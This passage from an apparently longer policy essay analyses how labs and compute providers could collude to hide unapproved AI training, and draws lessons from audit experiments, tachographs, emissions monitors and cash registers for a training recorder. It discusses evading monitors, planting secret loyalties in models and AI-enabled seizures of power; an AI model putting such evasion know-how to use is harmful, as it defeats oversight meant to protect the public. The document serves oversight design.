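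*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of bargain. In one, the supervisor finds a violation and agrees to misreport it. In the other, the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. A compute provider that agreed not to monitor a lab would have no finding to suppress, so investigators would have less evidence to find. They might also be unable to tell the bargain from an honest privacy measure, such as a bare-metal lease with the provider's monitoring switched off.

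Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore advance bargains if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This is mildly encouraging for chip-hours and power readings, which providers collect cheaply, but less so for checking whether a dataset contains anything suspicious, which takes skilled people a long time.

### When a secret bargain pays

In a simple model, lab leadership and the provider both benefit from a bargain if

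joint gain > chance of detection × combined losses

Suppose a lab and its compute provider would together gain $1 billion by breaking a training rule, and exposure would cost them $20 billion in fines, lost business and lower share prices. The chance of detection must be above 5% to deter them, because 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion.

The size of the bribe depends on how the losses from exposure are split between the lab's leaders and the provider. Suppose the leaders receive the whole gain of $1 billion before any bribe is paid, exposure would cost them $12 billion and the provider $8 billion, and the chance of detection is 3%. The provider's expected loss is $240 million, so it will want at least that much. The leaders' expected loss is $360 million, so they can offer up to $640 million. Any payment between $240 million and $640 million suits both sides. If the chance of detection rises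 to 6%, the provider will want at least $480 million and the leaders can offer at most $280 million, so there is no deal.

Detection deters collusion only if punishment follows. If investigators could prove only half of the cases they detected, the chance of detection would have to exceed 10% to deter collusion. The losses must also fall on the people who agree to collude. A provider's shareholders would bear most of an $8 billion fine, while the manager who agreed to ignore a training job might lose only their job and some share options.

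This kind of bribe is also unusually easy to pay. An auditor who takes cash has to hide it, but a lab can reward its provider by renewing a large contract, and it will usually have an ordinary business reason to do so.

### Plots that put the colluders beyond punishment

The calculation assumes that someone can still punish the colluders after the plot succeeds. Forethought argues that people who seized power with AI could potentially keep it indefinitely, by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. Detection would then matter only if it came in time. If *d* is the chance of detection before the plot succeeds, and *s* is the chance that an undetected plot works, collusion pays when

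(1 − *d*) × *s* × gain > *d* × losses

Suppose, for illustration, that control of a state is worth $1 trillion to the plotters and that they would still lose $20 billion if caught. If an undetected plot were certain to work, *d* would have to exceed 98% to deter them. If it had only a 1% chance of working, *d* would have to exceed 33%. Raising the fines helps only up to a point, because the colluders can't lose more than they have. Against such a plot, a keyholder who can refuse to release a checkpoint is more useful than a custodian who can report the job a month later.

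A provider's executives would still have reason to hesitate. According to Forethought, a successful plotter could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems. Once the plotter held power, no court could enforce the plotter's promises, so the executives would be wise to demand payment in advance, and that payment might leave evidence.

But lab leadership would not have to tell the provider about the plot. It could ask for a small favour, such as less monitoring of one cluster, supposedly to protect trade secrets. The provider would then weigh a valuable contract against what looked like a minor breach.

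### Reluctance without a bargain

A provider can fail as a supervisor without colluding. Suppose its monitoring raises an alarm about training on machines that a lab has reserved for serving customers, and the provider earns $2 billion a year in profit from that lab. If reporting the alarm raised the chance of losing the lab's business by five percentage points, the expected cost would be $100 million a year. If staying silent carried a 1% chance of a scandal costing $5 billion, the expected cost would be $50 million. The provider would expect to lose less by staying silent, and its staff could tell themselves that the alarm was probably false.

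Heavier penalties for bribery would not change this decision, because nobody has offered a bribe. Brundage and colleagues describe similar pressure on organisations that assess AI models. These organisations need good relations with developers to get access to future models, so they may avoid findings that would threaten that access.

A contract can reduce the problem by leaving the provider less to decide, as an account control agreement does for a bank. The provider could reject every job that lacked the monitor's signature and forward every alarm automatically, without having to accuse its customer of anything.

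### Financial ties between labs and providers

By the end of 2025, several labs had financial ties to their suppliers that went far beyond ordinary rental.

| Lab | Suppliers' ownership or investment | Main purchase commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft held about 27% | $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon over seven years, and reportedly $300 billion to Oracle over about five years |
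| Anthropic | Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google held about 14%. Nvidia and Microsoft had pledged up to $10 billion and $5 billion | $30 billion to Microsoft, and a Google chip deal worth tens of billions |
| Google's AI lab | The lab and the cloud business belong to the same company | None needed |

These commitments also make the provider depend on the lab. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. If OpenAI moved its business elsewhere or ran into serious trouble, Microsoft would lose a large part of its expected future income.

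A compute provider that owns shares in a lab has a reason to prevent violations, because a scandal would reduce the value of those shares. For the same reason, it has an incentive to keep quiet about a violation that has already happened. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. If a report of secret training cut that valuation by a fifth, Microsoft's 27% stake would lose about $27 billion. A provider can face this conflict even if it has no influence over the lab. Google's stake in Anthropic carried no voting rights or board seats, according to court filings from early 2025, but a scandal at Anthropic would still reduce the stake's value.

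At Google, one chief executive oversees both the cloud business and the AI lab. He could settle a disagreement between them with an instruction, so there would be no bargain for an investigator to find. The same is true of any lab that runs its own data centres.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the full set of measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

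Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform over two years. They studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, leaving 240 under the ordinary system and randomly selecting the other 233 for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
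2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

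Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it.

| Outcome | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
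| Smoke readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke readings that re-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of false reports of compliance, but some auditors still misreported. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the reformed plants. Differences in honesty between firms cannot explain that gap, so it is good evidence that the incentives changed the auditors' behaviour.

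About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

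The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. Plants polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit received a closure notice or lost their utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the researchers introduced it at all the reformed plants at once, so something else might have caused part of the jump.

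Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but their work was not re-checked, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. Even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency would help auditors get more work unless they were assigned at random.

### From hundreds of plants to a few labs

The experiment supports the claim that inspectors are less reliable when the companies they inspect choose and pay them, even under strict written rules. It also suggests that accurate reports change behaviour mainly when someone acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, but a monitor that discovered an unapproved training job could do much less without a contract, key or legal power.

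Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas only a few providers can supply a frontier lab. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that large firms with reputations to protect may have better reasons to be honest, but they add that even very concentrated markets in the US have not reliably produced honest reports. They cite a comparison of credit ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake, and a compute provider with a $250 billion contract also has a great deal at stake.

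The experiment also measured routine misreporting, from which auditors gained little. The highest and lowest accuracy pay differed by 17,500 rupees, or about $350. A bonus of that kind could encourage a provider's staff to investigate alarms properly, but it could not outweigh a billion-dollar bribe.

Pollution is also easier to re-check than training. A plant that discharges untreated waste this week will probably do so next week, so a second visit can expose a false report. A 22-minute fine-tuning job leaves nothing to measure ten days later unless someone has kept its data, power readings and log entry, so the second inspector must examine records that the provider and lab cannot alter.

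About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in the first year, despite the threat of closure. Better incentives for auditors did not get more plants to file, and they would not reveal a cluster that a lab had never declared.

### Remedies for a captured monitor

Using several providers makes each one less dependent on the lab, but it can also make evasion easier. If each of three providers independently has a 10% chance of being willing to collude, lab leadership has a 27% chance of finding at least one, the same as for the three outside keyholders in the five-holder example. More providers help if they all enforce the same rule and a job needs approval from a monitor that none of them can overrule.

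Random assignment suits auditors better than providers, because a lab can't move a giant cluster to a new company every year. But the pool of auditors is small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. If five firms were qualified and two of them were too close to a lab, a random draw would have a 40% chance of picking one of those two. If two firms were drawn to check the same records separately, the chance that both were too close to the lab would be 10%. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at a lab.

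A common fund can pay the auditor without giving the lab power over the fee. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a regulator's fund, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources, but recommend more research before choosing one. If six labs each spent $10 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise $60 million, enough for 200 auditors at $300,000 each. The labs must not be able to cut the fund after an unwelcome report. Central payment does much less to make a compute provider independent of the lab, because a $10 million monitoring fee is small compared with a contract worth billions.

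Re-checks would raise the chance of detection directly. With a joint gain of $1 billion and losses of $20 billion if caught, deterring a single false report requires a 5% chance of detection. Re-checking 20% of the provider's reports would be enough if the second inspector always recognised a false report. If the inspector recognised only one in five, the overall chance of detection would be 4%, which is too low.

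A monitor could test whether the provider is looking at all by launching harmless unapproved jobs and counting how many the provider reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar idea in theoretical work by the economist David Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the supervisor reports it. The test would expose a provider that had agreed to stop monitoring. A provider that ignored only jobs from one executive would pass, unless some of the planted jobs appeared to come from that executive. Someone at the lab would have to help arrange those jobs without telling its leaders.

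Whistleblower rewards make a bargain riskier when many people know about it. If 20 people know and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. If only three people know, the chance is about 6%, barely enough to deter the bargain in the example. Small jobs need few people, and automation may reduce the number further. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases and awarded one nearly $279 million in 2023. Such a scheme needs a law that punishes violations with fines. California's SB 53 protects some lab employees from retaliation but offers them no reward, and its protections for safety staff do not cover a provider's employees.

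Dividing the work between firms would force lab leadership to buy off more than one of them. If a second firm had to join the bargain and would lose $8 billion if exposed, the combined losses would rise from $20 billion to $28 billion, and a 3.6% chance of detection would be enough to deter collusion. This assumes that the second firm has no interest in protecting the lab. Existing investments make such a firm hard to find. Microsoft and Nvidia each have ties to more than one lab. In October 2025, OpenAI received the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, if it met certain targets.

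An insurer that had to pay for a lab's accidents would have a stronger interest in accurate reports, though no policy could cover the damage from a seizure of power. A competing cloud company would have reason to expose a violation, but it might also make false accusations or use what it learned to win the lab's business. That competitor could safely hold a second copy of the log's hashes and raise an alarm if they changed, while an auditor with no stake in either company examined the jobs themselves.

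## Historical record: recorders imposed on hauliers, power plants and shops

A lab's leaders would find it harder to buy silence if the evidence came from a device that the law required the lab to run. Governments have imposed such devices on several industries. Lorries carry devices that record driving hours, power stations have gas analysers in their chimneys, and shops in many countries use cash registers with a sealed memory. The company usually pays for the device, works next to it every day, and could often make more money if the device gave false readings. A lab would be in much the same position with a training recorder, which would log every training job for someone outside the lab.

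### Tachographs

A tachograph records when a lorry or coach is moving and whether its driver is driving, resting or doing other work. Police and inspectors use it to enforce limits on driving time. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) lists the main EU limits as nine hours a day (ten hours twice a week) and 56 hours a week, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. Hauliers have a strong motive to exceed these limits because staff account for 30% to 40% of their operating costs, according to the Commission's impact assessment *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011).

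The first tachographs marked a waxed paper disc, which was easy to falsify. Camera di Commercio's *The tachograph*, a guide from an Italian chamber of commerce, reports about 70,000 frauds or attempted frauds among a million vehicles checked in 2002. The EU therefore required a digital version in vehicles registered after 1 May 2006. A sensor at the gearbox sends an encrypted signal to a unit in the cab, and access to the unit depends on four kinds of smart card:

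- The driver's card is personal and stores a copy of the driver's activities.
- The company card lets the haulier download its own data and lock it against other companies.
- The workshop card lets a technician calibrate the unit.
- The control card lets police and inspectors read the records.

Only workshops approved by the national authorities may install, calibrate and seal a tachograph. This separates the installer from the haulier, but the haulier still chooses the workshop and pays it. The European Commission cites an estimate that around 30% of workshops in the paper-disc era had been involved in fraud. Authorities tried to exclude those workshops when approving workshops for the digital system.

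Since June 2019, new vehicles have needed a "smart" tachograph, which also uses satellite positioning to record where the vehicle is at certain moments. A second version, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, logs border crossings and can communicate with officers' equipment at the roadside. Existing lorries had to switch to the second version by 31 December 2024 if they had the oldest types of tachograph, and by 19 August 2025 if they had the first smart version, according to the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Educational Learning Period retrofit voor de nieuwe slimme tachograaf in vrachtwagens* (2025). Since 1 July 2026, according to the European Commission, vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes have also needed a tachograph if they carry goods across borders for payment.

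The full records stay in the vehicle, on the driver's card and in the haulier's files, and the authorities normally read them only during a check. A log custodian that received entries as jobs started would see far more than a traffic officer does.

### How often officers find tampering

EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work. In 2021 and 2022 they checked 4.7%, or 111.7 million working days, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024). Officers stopped 3.56 million vehicles, visited 84,128 companies and found about 3.03 million offences, or 2.7 for every 100 working days checked. Most of the offences involved driving time, breaks, rest or missing records.

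Manipulation and misuse of the tachograph made up 6% of roadside offences, up from 4% in the previous two years. Officers found about 1.53 million offences at the roadside, so roughly 92,000 were of this kind, or 26 for every 1,000 vehicles stopped. The true rate across all lorries could be higher, because officers miss some tampering, or lower, because they tend to stop vehicles that look suspicious.

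How much manipulation Dutch inspectors find depends greatly on which vehicles they check. In a 2017 answer to questions from the lower house of parliament, the government said that inspectors found some form of manipulation in about one in six vehicles at targeted inspections, but that this did not indicate the total extent. The Dutch transport inspectorate, ILT, found rates of 5% to 30% in various checks in 2017 and 2018. It also concluded that officers could hardly ever see newer forms of fraud at the roadside, and that some came to light only after a long investigation.

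It is hard to tell whether the digital tachograph reduced tampering. In 2011 the European Commission reported wide agreement among enforcement officers that the device was a great improvement, but the Commission had no historical figures on fraud to confirm this. In 2007 and 2008, officers found about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment, a category that includes faulty devices, in nine million roadside checks, or 3.3 for every 100 checks. In 2021 and 2022, the same category made up 11% of roadside offences, or about 4.7 for every 100 vehicles stopped. Better targeting could explain the increase, so the figures don't show whether tampering rose or fell.

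Two European associations of police and inspectors told the European Commission that about 30% of tachograph offences involved interference with the sensor's signal, and about 40% of tachograph fraud involved driver cards, such as using another driver's. Encryption protects a reading on its way to the cab but can't ensure that the sensor measured the movement correctly or that the cardholder is the person driving. Similarly, signing a training log can't ensure that the recorder was given a true description of the job.

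In 2009 the EU responded by requiring new tachographs to check the sensor's signal against an independent source of movement data, such as satellite positioning. Other faults took longer to address. The law set no minimum quality for seals, so some were fragile or easy to forge. It also had no procedure for replacing the encryption as code-breaking methods improved. A training recorder would need a seal standard and a plan for replacing its encryption from the beginning, because old equipment stays in use for years. Only 2% of the vehicles stopped in 2021 and 2022 had the smart tachograph introduced in 2019, while 12% still had paper discs.

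A recorder also needs people who can interpret its data. The number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081 between the two latest reporting periods, and their stock of analysis equipment fell by more than a third. Offence rates ranged from 0.08 per 100 working days in Latvia to 12.40 in Cyprus, according to the European Commission. Such a large difference probably reflects how countries check more than how their drivers behave.

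The Dutch transport inspectorate, ILT, complained that it could hardly act against installers and suppliers of manipulated tachographs because possessing one was not a criminal offence. It also complained that the penalties for fraud were small compared with the profits. Trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation* cites ILT's estimate that tachograph manipulation costs society up to €800 million a year.

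### Emissions monitors in the United States

Most American power stations that burn fossil fuels must continuously measure the sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide in their chimneys. Unlike hauliers, they install and maintain the monitors themselves. They send hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter, and the agency publishes them. Many of these plants are in emissions trading schemes that require the owner to hold an allowance for each ton emitted, so a low reading saves the owner money.

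A federal regulation, Part 75, limits what a plant can gain from controlling its own monitor. Every day the plant feeds the analyser a gas of known concentration and checks the reading. Every quarter it repeats the test at several concentrations. Once or twice a year, a testing team measures the chimney gas with separate instruments, and the plant's monitor must normally agree with them within 10%. If the monitor fails a test, its readings are invalid until the plant fixes the fault.

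The plant must then fill the gap with substitute values, which get harsher as gaps become longer or more frequent. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, sets these values for sulphur dioxide:

| Share of operating hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | The level exceeded in only 10% of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
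| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | The level exceeded in only 5% of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially produce | The same |

Suppose a plant normally emits 100 units of sulphur dioxide an hour, exceeds 150 in only a tenth of its hours, and could emit up to 1,000. Its monitor fails for 30 hours, during which it emits 3,000 units. If the monitor has a good record, the plant must report 30 × 150 = 4,500 units. If the monitor has worked for less than 80% of the time, the plant must report 30 × 1,000 = 30,000 units, ten times the true amount. Plants that can prove their pollution controls were working may use lower values. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone switched the monitor off deliberately,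 because the plant must report the substitute figure whatever caused the failure.

Gaps in the monitoring data are rare. EPA (2021) examined 181 million hours of data from 3,963 combustion units between 2015 and 2019 and found that 99.4% of the hours had real measurements. The harshest substitute values applied to less than 0.3% of hours. We would expect this if the penalties worked, but there was no comparison group of plants without them, and reliable equipment may explain much of the result. The 99.4% figure also doesn't measure how many readings were false.

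The rule is lenient about short gaps, so a dishonest plant could benefit from switching off its monitor during a few hours of high emissions. But the lost hours would count against its record, and doing this often would move the plant to a harsher row of the table.

### Emissions monitors in China

China's experience shows how similar monitors can perform under weaker rules. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 Chinese companies had to upload hourly pollution readings to public websites. On 1 July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in heavily polluted, densely populated "key regions".

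Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared readings from Chinese coal plants' own monitors with measurements from a NASA satellite, which the plants could not influence. They had monitor data for 256 plants in four provinces, but a satellite can't separate the plumes of neighbouring plants, so they compared only 35 plants that provided at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

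The table converts their results from logarithmic units to percentages.

| Region | Change in sulphur dioxide reported by plants | Change measured by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Other regions, limit of 200 | Down 28% | Down 19% |
| Key regions, limit of 50 | Down 40% | No detectable change |

Where the new limit was fairly easy to meet, the plants' reports and the satellite data broadly agreed. Where it was very strict, plants reported a larger improvement that the satellite did not detect. Karplus and colleagues consider misreporting plausible but do not claim to have proved it. Plants may instead have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor. The sample for key regions was also small, and the satellite estimate's margin of error includes a real fall of about 17%, though not one of 40%.

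Gaps in the data also suggested falsification. In key regions after the deadline, plants that had stopped reporting for a few weeks, supposedly because their pollution controls were faulty, tended to report much better compliance when they resumed. There was little such change elsewhere. Yet plants in key regions openly reported breaking the new limit in about half of all hours, so falsification was far from universal.

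The penalty for falsifying data was historically lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, which gave a plant that could not comply a reason to lie. Regulations also initially gave little guidance on how to identify falsified data. Karplus and colleagues recommend increasing the penalties and requiring monitoring of every boiler whenever it operates.

### Cash registers

Governments also require recorders in shops and restaurants, where owners can avoid tax by hiding sales. An owner can delete a sale from the register or never enter it, and a sealed memory helps only with deletion.

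Sweden's system, which dates from 2010, is meant to deal with both. Most businesses that take cash or card payments from the public must have a certified register connected to a control unit. The unit stores data about each receipt in a form that only the tax agency can read. The business must offer every customer a receipt. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, make test purchases and count customers to check whether the register matches the trade they observe. In a 2013 evaluation, the Swedish Tax Agency estimated that the requirement had raised tax revenue by about 3 billion kronor a year. The agency was judging its own programme, and it had to estimate what businesses would have reported without the requirement.

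The evidence is stronger for giving customers a reason to check the record. From 2007 the Brazilian state of São Paulo offered tax rebates and lottery tickets to shoppers who asked for a receipt with their taxpayer number on it. Shoppers could then check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it hadn't. Joana Naritomi, in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019), compared retailers with wholesalers, which rarely sell to the public, and found that the programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over four years.

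The shopper is useful because every sale has a second party who knows it took place. A secret training job has no customer, so the nearest equivalent would be a keyholder or compute provider whose help the job needs and who keeps a separate record of that help.

### Why some recorders work better than others

The better systems have several features in common, though none has all of them in a strong form.

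| Feature | Tachograph | US emissions monitor | Chinese emissions monitor around 2014 | Training recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity that others can check | Movement, compared with a second source | Gas concentration, compared with reference gases and separate instruments | Gas concentration, which researchers compared with satellite data | Power and chip-hours, but not the purpose of the training |
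| Independent installer | Approved workshop, paid by the haulier | No, but regular tests against outside standards | No | Possible |
| Penalty for gaps | Missing records are an offence | Increasingly harsh substitute values | Weak | Possible, but hard to price |
| Surprise inspection | Yes, at the roadside | Less important than routine tests | Limited capacity | Needs a right to enter the building |
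| State behind the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with low penalties for falsification | Not at present |

This comparison can't establish how much each feature contributes, because no government has removed them one at a time, and American and Chinese power plants differ in many other ways. The comparison does suggest that an independent installer is less important than it first appears. American plants install their own monitors and still produce nearly complete data, while independent workshops were a major source of tachograph fraud. Frequent tests against something the company doesn't control may matter more.

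### Installing and testing a training recorder

Training recorders could have better installers than tachographs do. In 2011 about six million vehicles in the EU had tachographs, so governments had to rely on private workshops to install them. Only a few companies train frontier models, in a fairly small number of large data centres, so a regulator could send its own staff to install and seal the recorders, or pay specialists from a common fund to do it.

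Power plants test their analysers by feeding them reference gas. The regulator could test the recorders similarly. At an unpredictable time, it could run a job whose chip count, code and data it already knew, then check that the recorder logged it correctly. Staff would not need to know in advance which job was the test.

The regulator could also compare each server's power readings with the log, but this is a weaker check than a sulphur dioxide monitor in a power plant's chimney. The monitor measures the pollutant that the law limits, whereas an approved fine-tuning job and a forbidden one can use the same amount of power.

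### Making silence expensive

Part 75 is the most useful model for gaps in a training log. As with the power plants, nobody would have to prove that a gap was intentional. If a server stopped reporting, the monitor could assume that someone had used it for unapproved training. The lab would then have to treat any checkpoint the server could have produced, and every model later trained from it, as unapproved until an outsider had examined the checkpoint. After repeated gaps, keyholders could withhold further checkpoints from that part of the cluster.

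The American tolerances would be far too generous. A gap of 24 hours on one eight-chip server would leave time for about 65 of the 22-minute fine-tuning jobs described earlier. If a cluster of 100,000 chips recorded 99.4% of its activity, as the power plants did, the missing 0.6% would be 14,400 chip-hours a day, enough for about 4,900 such jobs.

But zero tolerance would be impractical. If 0.6% of server time were missing from the records of 12,500 servers, an average of 75 servers would be unrecorded at any moment, nearly all for innocent reasons. The rule would work better if it applied mainly to servers that could load a frontier checkpoint, and if a server that lost contact with the recorder automatically stopped training. A training job can usually wait and resume from its last checkpoint, whereas a power station can't shut down whenever its analyser fails, because people need the electricity.

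A penalty for missing records is also harder to set for a lab than for a power plant. When a plant's emissions data are missing, the regulator can substitute a number of tons, and the plant then needs that many allowances. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an hour of unrecorded training. Withholding approval from the resulting model is a reasonable alternative only if the lab needs that approval. It would not deter executives who wanted to use the model privately.

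### One violation or many

Surprise inspections work on hauliers partly because hauliers have to cheat repeatedly to make much money from it. If inspectors checked a random 4.7% of working days, a haulier that cheated on 50 days would have a 91% chance of being checked on at least one of them, compared with 4.7% for a haulier that cheated on a single day. (Real checks often cover several days at once, so the actual odds differ.) Power plants also pollute for thousands of hours a year, long enough for a satellite to detect a pattern, whereas an executive might need to plant a secret loyalty in an AI model only once.

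For this reason, random visits to a data centre would be less useful than random visits to a lorry depot. They would still help inspectors check whether the recorders were in place and their seals intact. Tampering with a recorder lasts longer than a single job, so an inspector has more chances to find it.

Checking stored records suits AI training better than spot checks like those at the roadside. In 2021 and 2022, officers found 3.81 offences per 100 working days when they examined records at company premises, compared with 2.11 at the roadside. The European Commission concludes that checks at premises are more efficient. The difference may be partly because, under EU rules, authorities must consider companies' past offences when choosing which to check. Stored records would still help with a lab, because a complete log kept outside the building would let auditors examine every job months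 later, without having to arrive at the right moment.

Access is another difference. Police can stop a lorry because it uses a public road. A lab's servers are in a private building, and a monitor without legal powers can enter only while the lab allows it.

### The role of the state

All these recorders exist because a government made them compulsory, so a haulier can't remove its tachograph by cancelling a contract with the installer. No government requires a training recorder. A lab could install one voluntarily, but its leaders could later remove it unless they had given someone else a right to object.

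The Chinese and Dutch cases also show that a legal duty is not enough if people can falsify the record with little consequence. A law on training recorders would need to punish tampering at least as severely as the violation it might conceal. It should cover suppliers and technicians who knowingly help, so that inspectors would not face the gap ILT complained about. The penalties would have to fall on individual executives as well as the company, because a fine that would ruin a small haulier would hardly affect a frontier lab.

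The balance of power between the state and the companies would be different too. In almost every EU country, at least 80% of road hauliers have fewer than ten employees, so no single one can do much to change the law. A few very large AI companies could lobby against the recorder or threaten to move training abroad, and a government that wanted their models for its own use might grant exemptions. But with so few companies to supervise, a regulator could keep inspectors permanently at each major site.

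### No agreed measure of a model's goals

The most important difference is that no instrument measures a model's goals. Speed and sulphur dioxide have agreed units, and competent technicians with good instruments will get nearly the same reading. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same model has a secret loyalty, and both might miss one.

A law would therefore have to regulate procedure rather than set a maximum level of disloyalty. For example, it could forbid any job that loads a frontier checkpoint without an approved program and dataset. Whether a job had those approvals is a question of fact that a recorder could help settle.

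Tachograph rules also rely on an indirect measure. Their main safety purpose is to prevent accidents caused by tired drivers, but the device records driving time rather than tiredness. This works reasonably well because long hours at the wheel make people tired, and researchers can compare driving time with accidents to decide where the limit should be. Nobody has comparable data on secret loyalties, so regulators would have little evidence about which procedures prevent them or how often reviewers miss something in a dataset they approve.

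A training recorder can make it difficult to bypass the reviewers, but it would not help them recognise dangerous data. It would therefore not help against the harmless-looking documents described earlier, which can pass on a hidden trait after reviewers have approved them.
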